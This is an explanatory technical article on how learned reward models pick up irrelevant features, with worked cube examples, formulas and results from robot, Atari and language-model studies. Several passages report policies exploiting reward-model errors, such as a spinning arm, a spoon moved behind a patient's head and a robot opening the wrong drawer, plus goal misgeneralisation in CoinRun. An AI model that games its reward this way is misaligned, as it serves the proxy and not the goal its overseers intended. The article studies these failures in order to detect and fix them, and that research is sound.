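# Making Learned Reward Models Ignore Irrelevant Features: Invariance Constraints and State Augmentation

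## How reward models learn, and why irrelevant features get in

A reward model is a learned function that scores behaviour with a number. Its input can describe one moment, a whole episode, or a question together with a chatbot's answer. Training then adjusts a policy, the part of an AI system that chooses actions, to make that number as high as possible. Researchers use reward models when nobody can write down the scoring rule. A few lines of code are enough to score a video game. For a task such as handing someone a cup of coffee, hand-written rules tend to leave out things the person cares about or contain loopholes that a policy can exploit, as Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) note in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*. Researchers therefore fit the function to examples of good behaviour, or to judgements about which of two behaviours is better.

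However, good behaviour often appears alongside features that have nothing to do with why it is good. Michaud and colleagues give the example of a car whose dashboard indicator lights up whenever the human driver brakes. A reward model that learns from this driver may learn to reward braking when the light is on, even though the light is not why the driver brakes. The light is an irrelevant feature, meaning a property of the input that could change without changing the true reward (papers also write distractor, nuisance or spurious feature). Its link with good driving is a spurious correlation, which need not hold in another car. Methods in this field aim for invariance, which means that the model's score stays the same when an irrelevant feature changes.

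### Learning from comparisons and from demonstrations

Most of the work uses reinforcement learning terms. At each step the world is in a state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$, and a new state follows with a probability that depends only on $s$ and $a$. For a reward model, the state is whatever it receives as input, such as a vector of positions, a camera image, or a prompt with its response. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory $\tau$ is the resulting sequence of states and actions. Its total reward $R(\tau)$ is the sum of the rewards at each step, often with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ below 1 per step.

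In preference learning the data are comparisons. Someone looks at two trajectories, A and B, and picks the better one. The usual assumption about how that person chooses is the Bradley-Terry model, which Tien, He and colleagues (2022), for instance, use in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \sigma\big(R(A) - R(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

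Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between the two totals. Anything that differs between A and B can therefore help explain the choice, and the yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information about which differences mattered.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from demonstrations instead. Its best-known form comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and assumes that a demonstrator produces a trajectory with probability

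$$P(\tau) = \frac{q(\tau)\, e^{R(\tau)}}{Z}.$$

Here $q(\tau)$ accounts for chance in the environment, and $Z$ is the sum of the numerator over all feasible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Among trajectories with the same $q$, those with equal reward are equally likely, and one more unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the formula as the distribution closest to the environment's own dynamics that reproduces the demonstrator's average features.

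Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described each route by 22 counts, such as miles of interstate or number of hard left turns, and made the reward a weighted sum of the counts. The gradient for each weight is the average count in the drivers' routes minus the average count in the routes that the current model predicts. This gradient can also reward an irrelevant feature. Suppose the counts had included billboards, which are more common on fast roads. If the weights started at zero, the first training step would raise the weight on billboards along with the weight on fast roads, because the drivers' routes would pass more billboards than random routes. Later steps could undo this only if the number of billboards on a route didn't always rise and fall with the miles of fast road.

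This ambiguity has long been a concern in IRL. Ziebart and colleagues point out that a reward of zero everywhere makes any demonstration optimal, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still introduces the problem as ill-posed because infinitely many rewards could explain an expert's behaviour. Maximum entropy resolves part of the ambiguity by choosing the least committed distribution over trajectories that fits the feature averages. It cannot distinguish between two features that rise and fall together on every feasible trajectory. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), which uses the same training objective, describes a robot arm whose one demonstrated path past a table could mean "stay close to the person", "avoid the laptop", both, or a preference for curved paths.

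When the environment is deterministic and only two trajectories are feasible, the maximum-entropy formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula, so one example can illustrate both.

### Two cubes

A robot should pick the larger of two cubes. In every training pair the larger cube is red and the smaller one blue, and the annotator always prefers the larger. (The example follows Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), who use boxes in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* and also test the idea on simulated robots.) Write size as 1 for large and 0 for small, colour as 1 for red and 0 for blue, and let a cube's score be

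$$r = w_{\text{size}} \cdot \text{size} + w_{\text{colour}} \cdot \text{colour}.$$

The large red cube scores $w_{\text{size}} + w_{\text{colour}}$ and the small blue cube scores 0, so the annotator's choice has probability $\sigma(w_{\text{size}} + w_{\text{colour}})$, which depends only on the sum of the weights. The reward we want, $(w_{\text{size}}, w_{\text{colour}}) = (4, 0)$, predicts the label with probability $\sigma(4) = 0.982$. So do (0, 4), which ignores size, and (7, −3), which penalises red. All weights that sum to 4 fit the data equally well, and adding more comparisons of the same kind would not change that.

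Training still has to produce one pair of weights. The loss is $-\log \sigma(d)$, where $d$ is the difference in score, and its gradient points along the difference between the two cubes' features, here (1, 1). Each step of gradient descent from (0, 0) therefore adds the same amount to both weights. With no counterexamples, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so training has to be stopped at some point. If it stops when the weights sum to 4, they are (2, 2). If the colours are then swapped, so that the robot faces a large blue cube and a small red one, both cubes score 2 and the predicted probability of the right choice is 0.5. Longer training doesn't change this, because the two weights stay equal.

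If we encode red as 2 instead of 1, the cubes and the annotator stay the same, but the difference in features becomes (1, 2). The weight on colour now grows twice as fast as the weight on size, and the score difference $w_{\text{size}} + 2w_{\text{colour}}$ reaches 4 at weights of (0.8, 1.6). On the training pairs, the model still gives the right choice a probability of 0.982. With the colours swapped, the large blue cube scores 0.8 and the small red cube 3.2, so the right choice gets a probability of only 0.08. Longer training makes this worse. If we had encoded red as 0.5, that probability would have been 0.92, and the model would have looked sensible.

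When features are perfectly correlated in the training data, the data cannot show which one matters, so how much the model relies on each depends on something else. In this example, it depended on the unit of measurement. The designer can provide a better basis, for example by specifying that colour is irrelevant or adding a pair with the colours swapped. Otherwise, what the model learns will depend on the units, the starting weights or the architecture.

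Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) studied the same effect in neural network classifiers in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They distinguish a feature's predictivity, the share of training examples in which it points to the correct label, from its availability, how easily a model can extract and use it. *Sometimes less is more* (October 2026) still uses both definitions. They hid two features in a 100-dimensional input, a "core" one with predictivity 0.9 and a "shortcut" one, and increased the shortcut's scale. When both features were equally predictive, the networks relied on the larger one. With enough amplification, they relied on the shortcut even when it was less predictive, for instance at 64 times the scale and a predictivity of 0.85. Deeper networks showed a stronger bias. In images, the area an object covered had a similar effect to scale, and a standard vision network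 relied on the larger object even when the smaller one was more predictive. A model trained on a robot's camera images could likewise rely on a large coloured table instead of the small cube on it.

Their finding that linear models, like the one above, were relatively unbiased seems to conflict with the cubes example. The difference is that their two features were not perfectly correlated, so a linear model could learn from the data how much to rely on each. Predictivity and availability are also less separate than their definitions suggest. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut becomes more available the more closely it correlates with the true label.

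### When the correlation is imperfect

Perfect correlation is rare. Suppose that one training pair in ten has the colours swapped, and that the annotator chooses as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, with true weights (4, 0). Over many comparisons, the large cube wins 98.2% of the time in both kinds of pair. The ordinary pairs require $w_{\text{size}} + w_{\text{colour}} = 4$, and the swapped pairs require $w_{\text{size}} - w_{\text{colour}} = 4$. Only (4, 0) satisfies both, so one swapped pair in ten is enough to recover the true weights.

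This holds well beyond cubes. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed what a learner could recover from unlimited data. If people compare all possible pieces of trajectory, and make errors of exactly the form that Bradley-Terry assumes, their comparisons determine the reward of every transition that can occur. The errors help because their frequency shows how much better one option is. If a cube wins 98.2% of the time, the learner can work out the difference in reward, but if it always wins, the learner can tell only that it is better. A correctly specified model with enough varied data therefore gets rid of spurious correlations. They name finite data and wrong assumptions about people as the limits of their analysis, and real projects have both problems.

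The problem is easiest to see in small datasets. If one pair in ten is swapped, a set of twenty comparisons has a 12% chance of containing no swapped pairs, which leaves size and colour perfectly correlated. Label noise also does the most harm when there are few swapped pairs. Twenty comparisons contain two on average, and if the annotator mislabels one of those two, the best fit gives each outcome of a swapped pair a probability of one half, so colour gets as much weight as size ($w_{\text{size}} = w_{\text{colour}}$).

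Coverage can also fail in a way that more data does not fix. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) gives an example in which an agent has to walk to a goal while carrying a glass of water. The water ripples as the agent moves and settles when it stops. On trajectories that go straight to the goal and end there, still water coincides with success. Only a trajectory that stops somewhere else breaks this correlation, and competent demonstrators do not stop somewhere else, so better demonstrations reveal less about what the goal was. Tien and colleagues describe a feeding robot with the same gap in its data. Nearly every trajectory brings the spoon to the patient's mouth from the front, so moving the spoon forward is almost the same as moving it closer to the mouth until it passes behind the head.

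More data of the same kind does not help when the model has the wrong form. If the robot's camera measures size badly, colour carries information about size within the training data, and the most accurate possible predictor uses it. Hermann and colleagues allow for this by measuring a network's bias against that of the best possible classifier, which itself relies on the shortcut to some degree. A missing variable has a similar effect, because the model relies on correlated variables instead.

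A model can learn to use a spurious feature even when the relevant feature determines every label. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) show this for linear classifiers on deliberately easy tasks in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, and they identify two causes. The first is geometric. Separating many varied examples with the relevant feature takes larger weights than separating a few, so a classifier can keep its overall weights small by using the spurious feature for most of the data and the relevant feature for the exceptions. The second is statistical and comes from stopping gradient descent after a finite time.

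The cubes show the statistical one. If one pair in ten is still swapped but every label is correct, gradient descent in small steps from zero gives weights of about 2.87 on size and 1.13 on colour by the time the right choice on ordinary pairs gets the same probability as before, 0.982. Training stops there, and the right choice on a swapped pair gets a probability of 0.85. With further training, the weight on size keeps growing slowly while the weight on colour levels off near 1.1, so colour's share of the score approaches zero but never reaches it.

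### Why this matters more for rewards

An image classifier that relies on backgrounds makes mistakes on unusual photographs, but its average error is small if people rarely give it such photographs. A reward model's inputs come from policy training, which searches for states that score highly and so tends to move toward states where the model's score is too high.

The cube model with weights (2, 2) ranks every training pair correctly and scores both cubes in a swapped pair equally. It gives the large red cube a score of 4. If the robot then roams a room containing a small warning lamp, with size 0 and a red three times as strong as any cube's, the lamp scores 6. No training pair contained anything like the lamp, and neither would a test set from the same source, but a policy that explores the room will find the lamp and settle on it. Tien and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained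 policies on learned rewards. Optimisation moved behaviour away from the states in the reward model's training data, towards states where the learned reward was high and the true reward was low. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues call this "causal Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

A new environment makes the problem worse, even without a search. Skalse and colleagues prove that even infinitely many demonstrations do not constrain the reward for transitions that were impossible in the training environment. They also show that if the reward can depend on the next state and the transition probabilities change, the expected rewards of the affected actions can be set to any values by some reward function that still fits the demonstrations perfectly. If the training factory had no blue cubes, the learned reward in a factory with blue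 cubes depends on the learning algorithm's inductive biases.

An agent can learn the wrong goal even with a correct reward model. In the video game CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level during training. Agents that receive the true reward for reaching it can still learn to run right and ignore the coin when it is placed elsewhere. This fault in the policy is called goal misgeneralisation. Its remedies overlap with those for faulty reward models, but fixing one problem does not fix the other.

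### Two terms with two meanings

"State augmentation" refers to two nearly opposite practices. In *S4RL*, Sinha, Mandlekar and Garg (2021) use it to mean making altered copies of a state, for example by adding a little random noise to a robot's joint angles, and training on the copies as well. This is safe only if the copy's true reward is about the same as the original's, which they explicitly assume. "State perturbation" is a clearer name, at least when the alterations affect only features that are meant to be irrelevant. In *Masked IRL*, for example, Hwang and colleagues add noise to the parts of the state that an instruction makes irrelevant.

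Elsewhere, "state augmentation" means adding variables to the state. Suppose a robot should earn a reward for bringing coffee only if someone ordered it. The current scene doesn't show whether anyone did, so *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) has the robot keep an extra variable, "coffee ordered and not yet served", after which the reward depends on the state alone. *HIRL* (2016) does something similar within IRL by adding a list of zeros and ones that records which subgoals the agent has already passed. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) adds the reward accumulated so far. "State enlargement" describes all three. Enlargement lets a reward depend on something it could not depend on before, while perturbation discourages a dependence that is already possible. Perturbing the wrong feature trains the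 model to ignore something that matters, whereas enlargement adds a variable that may correlate with the labels by accident.

Papers about reward learning use "invariance" in two senses. A fixed reward is invariant to a feature, such as colour, if $r(s) = r(\tilde{s})$ whenever $\tilde{s}$ differs from $s$ only in that feature. In the title of Skalse and colleagues' paper, "invariance" means that the data or the best policy stays the same when the reward itself changes.

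The classic result of that second kind is by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. One can multiply a reward by a positive constant, or add a term

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state, and the best policy remains the best. (Engineers use this to give a learning agent hints, a practice known as reward shaping.) The reason is that the added terms cancel along a trajectory. Each $\gamma\Phi(s')$ meets a $-\Phi(s')$ at the next step, and after discounting only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left, which depends on where the agent started and not on what it did. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) puts it in terms of credit: from a given starting state every policy loses the same amount, so their order cannot change. For tasks without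 end this requires $\Phi$ to stay within bounds. And as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, single steps around a loop may still pay a positive bonus; it is the discounted total that no amount of looping can raise. Without further knowledge of the environment, no other kind of added term is guaranteed to be safe.

Neither kind of invariance implies the other. Let $\Phi$ be 1 while the robot's gripper holds a red cube and 0 otherwise. Adding the corresponding shaping term to the true reward for picking large cubes gives the robot a bonus for gripping a red cube, a small penalty for each step it holds on, and a larger penalty for letting go. This reward depends on colour, but the best policy is still to pick the larger cube. Conversely, a reward equal to minus the cube's size is invariant to colour, but the best policy under it is to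 pick the smaller cube.

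## Testing whether a reward model relies on irrelevant features

Several tests can show whether a reward model relies on irrelevant features, and it makes sense to start with those that take the least work. The simplest needs only some held-out comparisons. The most demanding is to train a policy on the reward and count how often it completes the task. The simpler tests often miss this reliance, as Tien and colleagues showed in 2022 in the first systematic study of the problem in preference learning.

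### Held-out accuracy

Held-out accuracy is the share of comparisons kept out of training in which the model scores the preferred trajectory higher. Tien and colleagues measured it on three simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm. The researchers generated trajectories with an expert policy that acted at random between 0% and 100% of the time. Comparing every pair of 324 trajectories gave 52,326 comparisons, which they labeled using each task's true reward function. They hid this function from the learner. They then trained some policies on the learned reward and others on the true one.

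| Task | Test accuracy of the learned reward | Success rate, trained on learned reward | Success rate, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.966 | 0.100 | 0.827 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.603 | 0.990 |
| Itch Scratching | 0.928 | 0.013 | 0.970 |

Weak policy training cannot explain these failures, because the policies scored very well on the learned reward. In Reacher, the failing policy scored 45.0 on the learned reward, compared with only 3.4 for the policy trained on the true reward. The failing policies also scored higher on the learned reward in the other two tasks.

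The Reacher arm folded up and spun. In the training data, states with high reward had slightly higher joint speeds, so the reward model had learned a small bonus for speed. The data included no examples of the arm spinning fast, and at very high speeds the bonus outweighed everything else. The same model correctly ranked a folded, motionless arm below one that touched the target.

In Feeding, the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head, where the training data had the gap described earlier. One input was the difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, which changes sign at the mouth. The true reward is highest when this difference is zero, but the model's score kept rising as the spoon moved behind the head.

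Training on more comparisons improved the policy in Feeding but not in Reacher. In Feeding, increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 0.057 to 0.603. In Reacher, test accuracy rose from 0.939 to 0.966, but the policy's true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7. The model also received less new information than the increase in comparisons suggests, because the number of underlying trajectories only grew from 40 to 324.

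### Distractors and label noise

To look for causes, Tien and colleagues then removed the eight of Reacher's 13 inputs that are irrelevant to its true reward, including the joint speeds. This drastically improved the policy but raised test accuracy only slightly. When they left some of the eight in, the policy's performance fell almost linearly with the number left.

Removing the distractors did not help in Feeding, where the main problem was that the model had learned the wrong function of a relevant feature, the difference between spoon and mouth. A reward for feeding someone has to use that feature, and deleting irrelevant inputs does not correct how the model uses it. The researchers also estimated how far each policy's states were from the reward model's training states, using a symmetric Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same. Without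 distractors, the divergence fell from 18.7 to 8.6 in Itch Scratching but rose from 4.7 to 7.0 in Feeding.

To test the effect of label noise, they simulated four kinds of imperfect annotator. One chose at random with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula, one gave less weight to early parts of a trajectory, one skipped pairs in which both trajectories were poor, and one gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. The policies got much worse even though test accuracy stayed high. With the Bradley-Terry annotator and the one that skipped pairs, test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels. The Bradley-Terry annotator mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs, and adding more of its comparisons made the policy worse.

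Skalse and colleagues showed that Bradley-Terry errors help identify the reward, but their result does not apply here because each pair had only one label and the trajectories covered a small part of the state space. The effect of noise also depended on whether distractors were present. In Feeding, the Bradley-Terry annotator raised the divergence from 4.7 to 13.2 with distractors, but only from 7.0 to 8.0 without them.

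Recent work on language models has found the same weakness in held-out accuracy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Part of the reason is that accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally. If a wrongly ranked bad answer still scores below the average of the policy's current outputs, training generally does not make it more common, so the error does little harm.

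Accuracy is more useful when the search for high-reward answers is weak. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that scores on its benchmark strongly predict how well a reward model does in best-of-N sampling, where a fixed language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. Best-of-N sampling can only select answers that the language model already gives, whereas training can lead it to give new ones. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy may mislead when a policy's answers differ greatly from those in the benchmark. High held-out accuracy also does not show which features the reward model uses, though low accuracy is still a good reason to stop and fix the model.

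### Accuracy when the correlation is reversed

The next test keeps the task the same but reverses the suspected correlation, for example by swapping the colours of the two cubes. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues ran this test in 2026 on four simulated tasks in which a robot must pick, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. They trained one ordinary Bradley-Terry model per task, first on vectors of positions and properties and then on camera images.

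| Task | Vectors, colours as in training | Vectors, colours swapped | Images, colours as in training | Images, colours swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 0.980 | 0.540 | 0.833 | 0.167 |
| Push | 1.000 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.610 |
| Place | 1.000 | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.460 |
| Pull | 1.000 | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.053 |

On swapped pairs, an accuracy near zero is more informative than one near 0.5, which could mean that colour and size cancel out or that the model is confused by anything new. The image-based model for pulling was perfect on ordinary pairs but wrongly chose the smaller cube in about 95% of swapped ones, so it was judging almost entirely by colour. The vector-based model for pushing lost very little accuracy, although colour and size were perfectly correlated in its training data too. As in the cubes calculation, something other than the correlation determined which feature the model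 used.

Images made the problem worse in all four tasks, which fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that networks favour features that are easy to extract. Backgrounds can also make it worse. In another experiment, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues gave the preferred trajectories one background colour and the rejected ones another. When they swapped the colours, accuracy fell to 0.233 on one pushing task and 0.113 on a second.

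The test works only if someone suspects the right feature and can produce the swapped pairs. It can also miss a moderate dependence. The cube model that had seen some swapped pairs ended with weights of 2.87 on size and 1.13 on colour. It scores a large blue cube at 2.87 and a small red one at 1.13, so it ranks every swapped pair correctly. But it scores the earlier warning lamp, with size 0 and a red three times as strong, at 3.39. In a room with the lamp and a large blue cube, a policy trained on this reward would choose the lamp.

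### Score variance when irrelevant inputs change

One can test how strongly a reward model depends on irrelevant inputs by changing them and measuring how much the score changes. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang and colleagues did this for a robot arm that hands over a coffee mug. The state has 19 numbers, and the person's preference determines which of them matter. The researchers added noise from a standard normal distribution to the irrelevant numbers, repeated this five times, and averaged the variance of the resulting scores. A model that ignores those inputs has a variance of zero.

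For the cube model above, adding this much noise to the colour input gives a reward variance of $1.13^2 \approx 1.3$. This figure needs a reference point, because multiplying the whole reward by ten would multiply the variance by a hundred without changing the best policy. A simple one is the variance from adding the same noise to a relevant input, which for the cube's size is $2.87^2 \approx 8.2$. The noise should also match the range over which each input can really vary, so a joint angle and a distance in metres need different amounts.

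On data from a real robot, the models that Hwang and colleagues trained to ignore irrelevant inputs had lower variance than a model without that training. Trajectories chosen with them also had lower regret, which is the true reward lost compared with the best available trajectory. Regret fell by 45% when a language model determined which inputs were irrelevant, and by 59% when the true preference did. This is some evidence that the variance measures something that matters for behaviour. However, the variance comparison favours their method, which already penalises changes in score under very similar noise.

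The test requires a correct list of irrelevant inputs and covers only the inputs on that list. It would have detected the speed bonus in Reacher but missed the spoon behind the head, because the spoon's position is relevant.

### Gradient saliency and hand-made inputs

Without such a list, one can test which inputs affect the reward. Gradient saliency computes the derivative of the reward with respect to each input, $\partial R / \partial (s, a, s')$, for a given transition. These derivatives are the weights in a linear model, but in a neural network they differ from state to state and describe only the effect of small changes. Michaud and colleagues, who in 2020 were among the first to apply such methods to learned rewards, also used occlusion maps for games. These maps blur one region of the image at a time and record how much the reward changes. They also made inputs by hand to test specific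 guesses.

The researchers' simplest example is a grid in which an agent has to reach a goal block, placed at random in one of two corners. The true reward is 1 when the agent covers the goal and 0 otherwise. Because the agent hides the goal when it covers it, the goal's position has to be read from the previous image. But the learned model's gradients were concentrated on the new image. The researchers guessed that the model had learned to give 1 whenever no goal was visible, and constructed transitions to test this. When they deleted the goal, the model gave almost 1 even though the agent hadn't reached a goal. It gave almost 0 when they included two goals and placed the agent on one, leaving the other visible.

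Policies trained on this learned reward in a grid with two goals did nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward, although one would expect the learned reward to fail there. This is probably because covering one goal still reduces the number in view, so reaching a goal scored higher than not reaching one. Michaud and colleagues point out that the same reward would fail badly if the grid contained an object that deleted all the goals, because the agent would head for that object.

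In the Atari game Seaquest, the reward model relied most on the score display. The display changed at the moment a point was scored, so the model could predict reward from the change in pixels. In Breakout the display updates one step too late to be useful, and the model relied on the ball instead. Although the ball seems a more sensible feature to rely on, the Breakout model did not lead to relatively better policies. With the display removed, policies trained on the learned reward earned 35% of what the true reward achieved in Breakout (90.1 against 258.5 points) and 58% in Seaquest (540 against 934).

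Saliency is therefore better for forming hypotheses than for predicting behaviour. It treats all changes in the score as equally important, whereas a policy depends on how the reward ranks its options. In Reacher, the gradient on joint speed was only slightly positive, but a small gradient over a huge range can produce a large reward. Tien and colleagues could explain the spinning because they also plotted how widely each input varied along the policy's own trajectories, which requires a trained policy. In Feeding, the gradient on the difference between the spoon and mouth positions was almost constant, when it should have changed sign as the spoon passed the mouth. Before training any policy, someone who knows the task could spot this by manually placing the spoon behind the head.

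### Distance to a known reward

In a benchmark the true reward is available, so one can measure how far the learned reward is from it. Simply subtracting one from the other would also count differences in scale and shaping, which leave the best policy unchanged. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, designed the EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to disregard such differences. It first replaces each reward by a corrected version,

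$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

in which $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are random states and actions. If someone has added a shaping term $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, the first term falls by $\Phi(s)$ and the average of $-R(s,A,S')$ rises by the same amount. The other averages cancel the rest. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two corrected rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and converts it to a distance between 0 and 1:

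$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The choice of transitions can determine the measured distance. For the cube model trained with red encoded as 2, the correction only subtracts a constant. On the training cubes, the learned scores match the true scores of 4 and 0, so the distance is 0. On the swapped cubes, the true scores are still 4 and 0, but the learned scores are 0.8 and 3.2, so the correlation is −1 and the distance is 1, the maximum.

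Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage to show this weakness. It equals the true reward of a maze task except near one state on the far side of a wall, where it is higher than at the real goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.00005 on an expert's transitions and 0.017 on a random policy's. On transitions from a mixture of the two policies, which often got around the wall and then strayed, the distance was 0.397. A policy trained on Mirage had a true return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for one trained on the true reward.

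They also proved a regret bound, under which the policy that is best for a learned reward loses at most $16K\lVert R\rVert_2(1-\gamma)^{-1}D_{\text{EPIC}}$ of true return. Here $\lVert R\rVert_2$ is the size of the true reward over the coverage distribution, and $K$ is an upper limit on how many times more often an optimal policy makes any transition than the coverage distribution does. For a uniform distribution over states, actions and next states, the guaranteed value of $K$ is the number of such triples, or 40,000 in a ten-by-ten grid with four moves. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is then 64 million times the product of the reward's size and the distance. It therefore guarantees no loss at a distance of zero, but hardly limits the loss at a distance of 0.1.

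Tien and colleagues used EPIC to measure how far learned rewards were from the true reward, both on the reward model's training data and on transitions the policy reached. On the training data in Feeding, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect labels (0.136 against 0.165), but on the policy's transitions it was further away (0.164 against 0.130). Similarly, a larger network's reward was closer than a smaller one's on the training data (0.210 against 0.233) but further away on the policy's transitions (0.707 against 0.598). In both comparisons, a researcher who checked only the training data would have picked the worse reward.

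Later distances address some of EPIC's faults. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) uses knowledge of the environment's dynamics so that the correction does not evaluate a learned reward on transitions far from its training data. *STARC* (2023) proves that a small EPIC distance does not limit the share of obtainable reward a policy may lose, and that the EPIC distance can be above zero for two rewards that rank all policies identically. According to the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the STARC distances give upper and lower bounds on the difference in performance. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) adds another distance with a regret bound. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) instead compares how the learned and true rewards rank whole trajectories, because training policies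 in its environments would take too many resources.

All of these need the true reward or a good substitute for it. Gleave and colleagues suggest that benchmark makers could fit a substitute to a large set of human data and use it to judge rewards learned from less data. Outside benchmarks, they suggest measuring the distances between reward models trained with different methods or data and grouping the ones that are close together. They consider a larger group more likely to be correct because several methods produced similar results.

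### Training a policy and measuring what it does

The last test is to train a policy on the learned reward and measure its true return, or have people judge its behaviour. This is the only test that actively searches for errors in the reward. Gleave and colleagues explain that it can still mislead, because a good reward looks bad if policy training fails, and a bad reward looks good if its errors happen not to matter in the test environment. For example, suppose a person prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The policy chooses A and passes the test, but if A becomes unavailable, it chooses C even though the person prefers B.

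Comparing the learned reward's scores for different policies helps with the first problem. In a fourth task, HalfCheetah, in which a simulated animal runs, Tien and colleagues trained a policy on the reward learned from their largest dataset, and it performed poorly. The learned reward scored that policy at 191 and the policy trained on the true reward at 816, so it ranked the two correctly, and the poor performance came from policy training.

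Testing for the second problem requires an environment where the correlations from training no longer hold. In 2024, Chen and colleagues built a benchmark for this, Confusing Minigrid, which has six small grid tasks. Depending on the task, the misleading cue is an extra input (the rippling water described earlier), the goal's position or an object's colour. The position and colour cues hold in 90% of training episodes, but the goal's position or the colours can vary freely at test time.

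They found that ordinary preference learning often succeeded in one run and failed in the next. In a task where the agent has to cross a row of lava, its average return over five runs was 8.7, with a standard deviation of 12.8. In some runs the reward model learned to reward the goal, and in others the still water. A large spread between runs with different random starting weights is therefore a warning sign, because it suggests that the data fit more than one reward.

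The proposed remedy, IMPEC, keeps a range of plausible weights for the reward model and selects the trajectory whose rank would most reduce the uncertainty about them. A person then places that trajectory in an ordered list, which gives a comparison with every other trajectory on the list. In the lava task, this raised the average return to 17.7 and cut the standard deviation to 2.0. Ordinary learning needed 1,500 comparisons to become as consistent as IMPEC was with 300 questions.

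The evidence for IMPEC is modest. In 25 further runs, IMPEC failed twice and ordinary learning failed six times (p = 0.08), and IMPEC's improvement had a p-value below 0.05 on only one of the six tasks. The experiments also used preferences with fairly little noise, which matters because a wrong answer during sorting would misplace a trajectory relative to many others.

Tien and colleagues tried two other remedies, which worked less well. In one, they repeatedly added comparisons involving the policy's latest trajectories and continued training both the reward model and the policy. After 50 rounds, the reward model's test error was still low and the policy still performed poorly. In the other, they subtracted from the reward a penalty for leaving the training states, as estimated by a second network. The policy exploited that network's errors too, and performed even worse.

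These studies used small networks and simulated annotators. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested two recent general-purpose reward models that score a robot from camera images and an instruction, and found a failure that can go unnoticed even when a policy's success rate is measured. The robot had to open the middle one of several drawers. Training on the reward model Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but it also raised the rate at which the robot failed by opening the upper drawer, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. Training on the simulator's own signal of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures about the same. Training on the second model, RoboReward-8B, had effects similar to training on Robometer. On a physical robot, policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with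 8.3% before training.

Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. When the comparison included only wrong-drawer failures, the figure fell to 54%, close to chance. The overall figure was higher because most failures were clumsy attempts that achieved little, which are easy to recognise.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula. When training maximises reward with a penalty for moving away from the initial policy $\pi_0$, the best policy is

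$$\pi^*(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that a policy starts with 17% successes, 14% wrong-drawer failures and 69% other failures, and that the first two kinds each score one point more than the third. With $\beta = 1$, the formula gives 30%, 25% and 45%. Wrong-drawer failures nearly double even though the reward never prefers them to successes. They only have to outscore the behaviour that they replace, much as in the analysis by Shang and colleagues, where a wrong answer does harm if it scores above the policy's current average.

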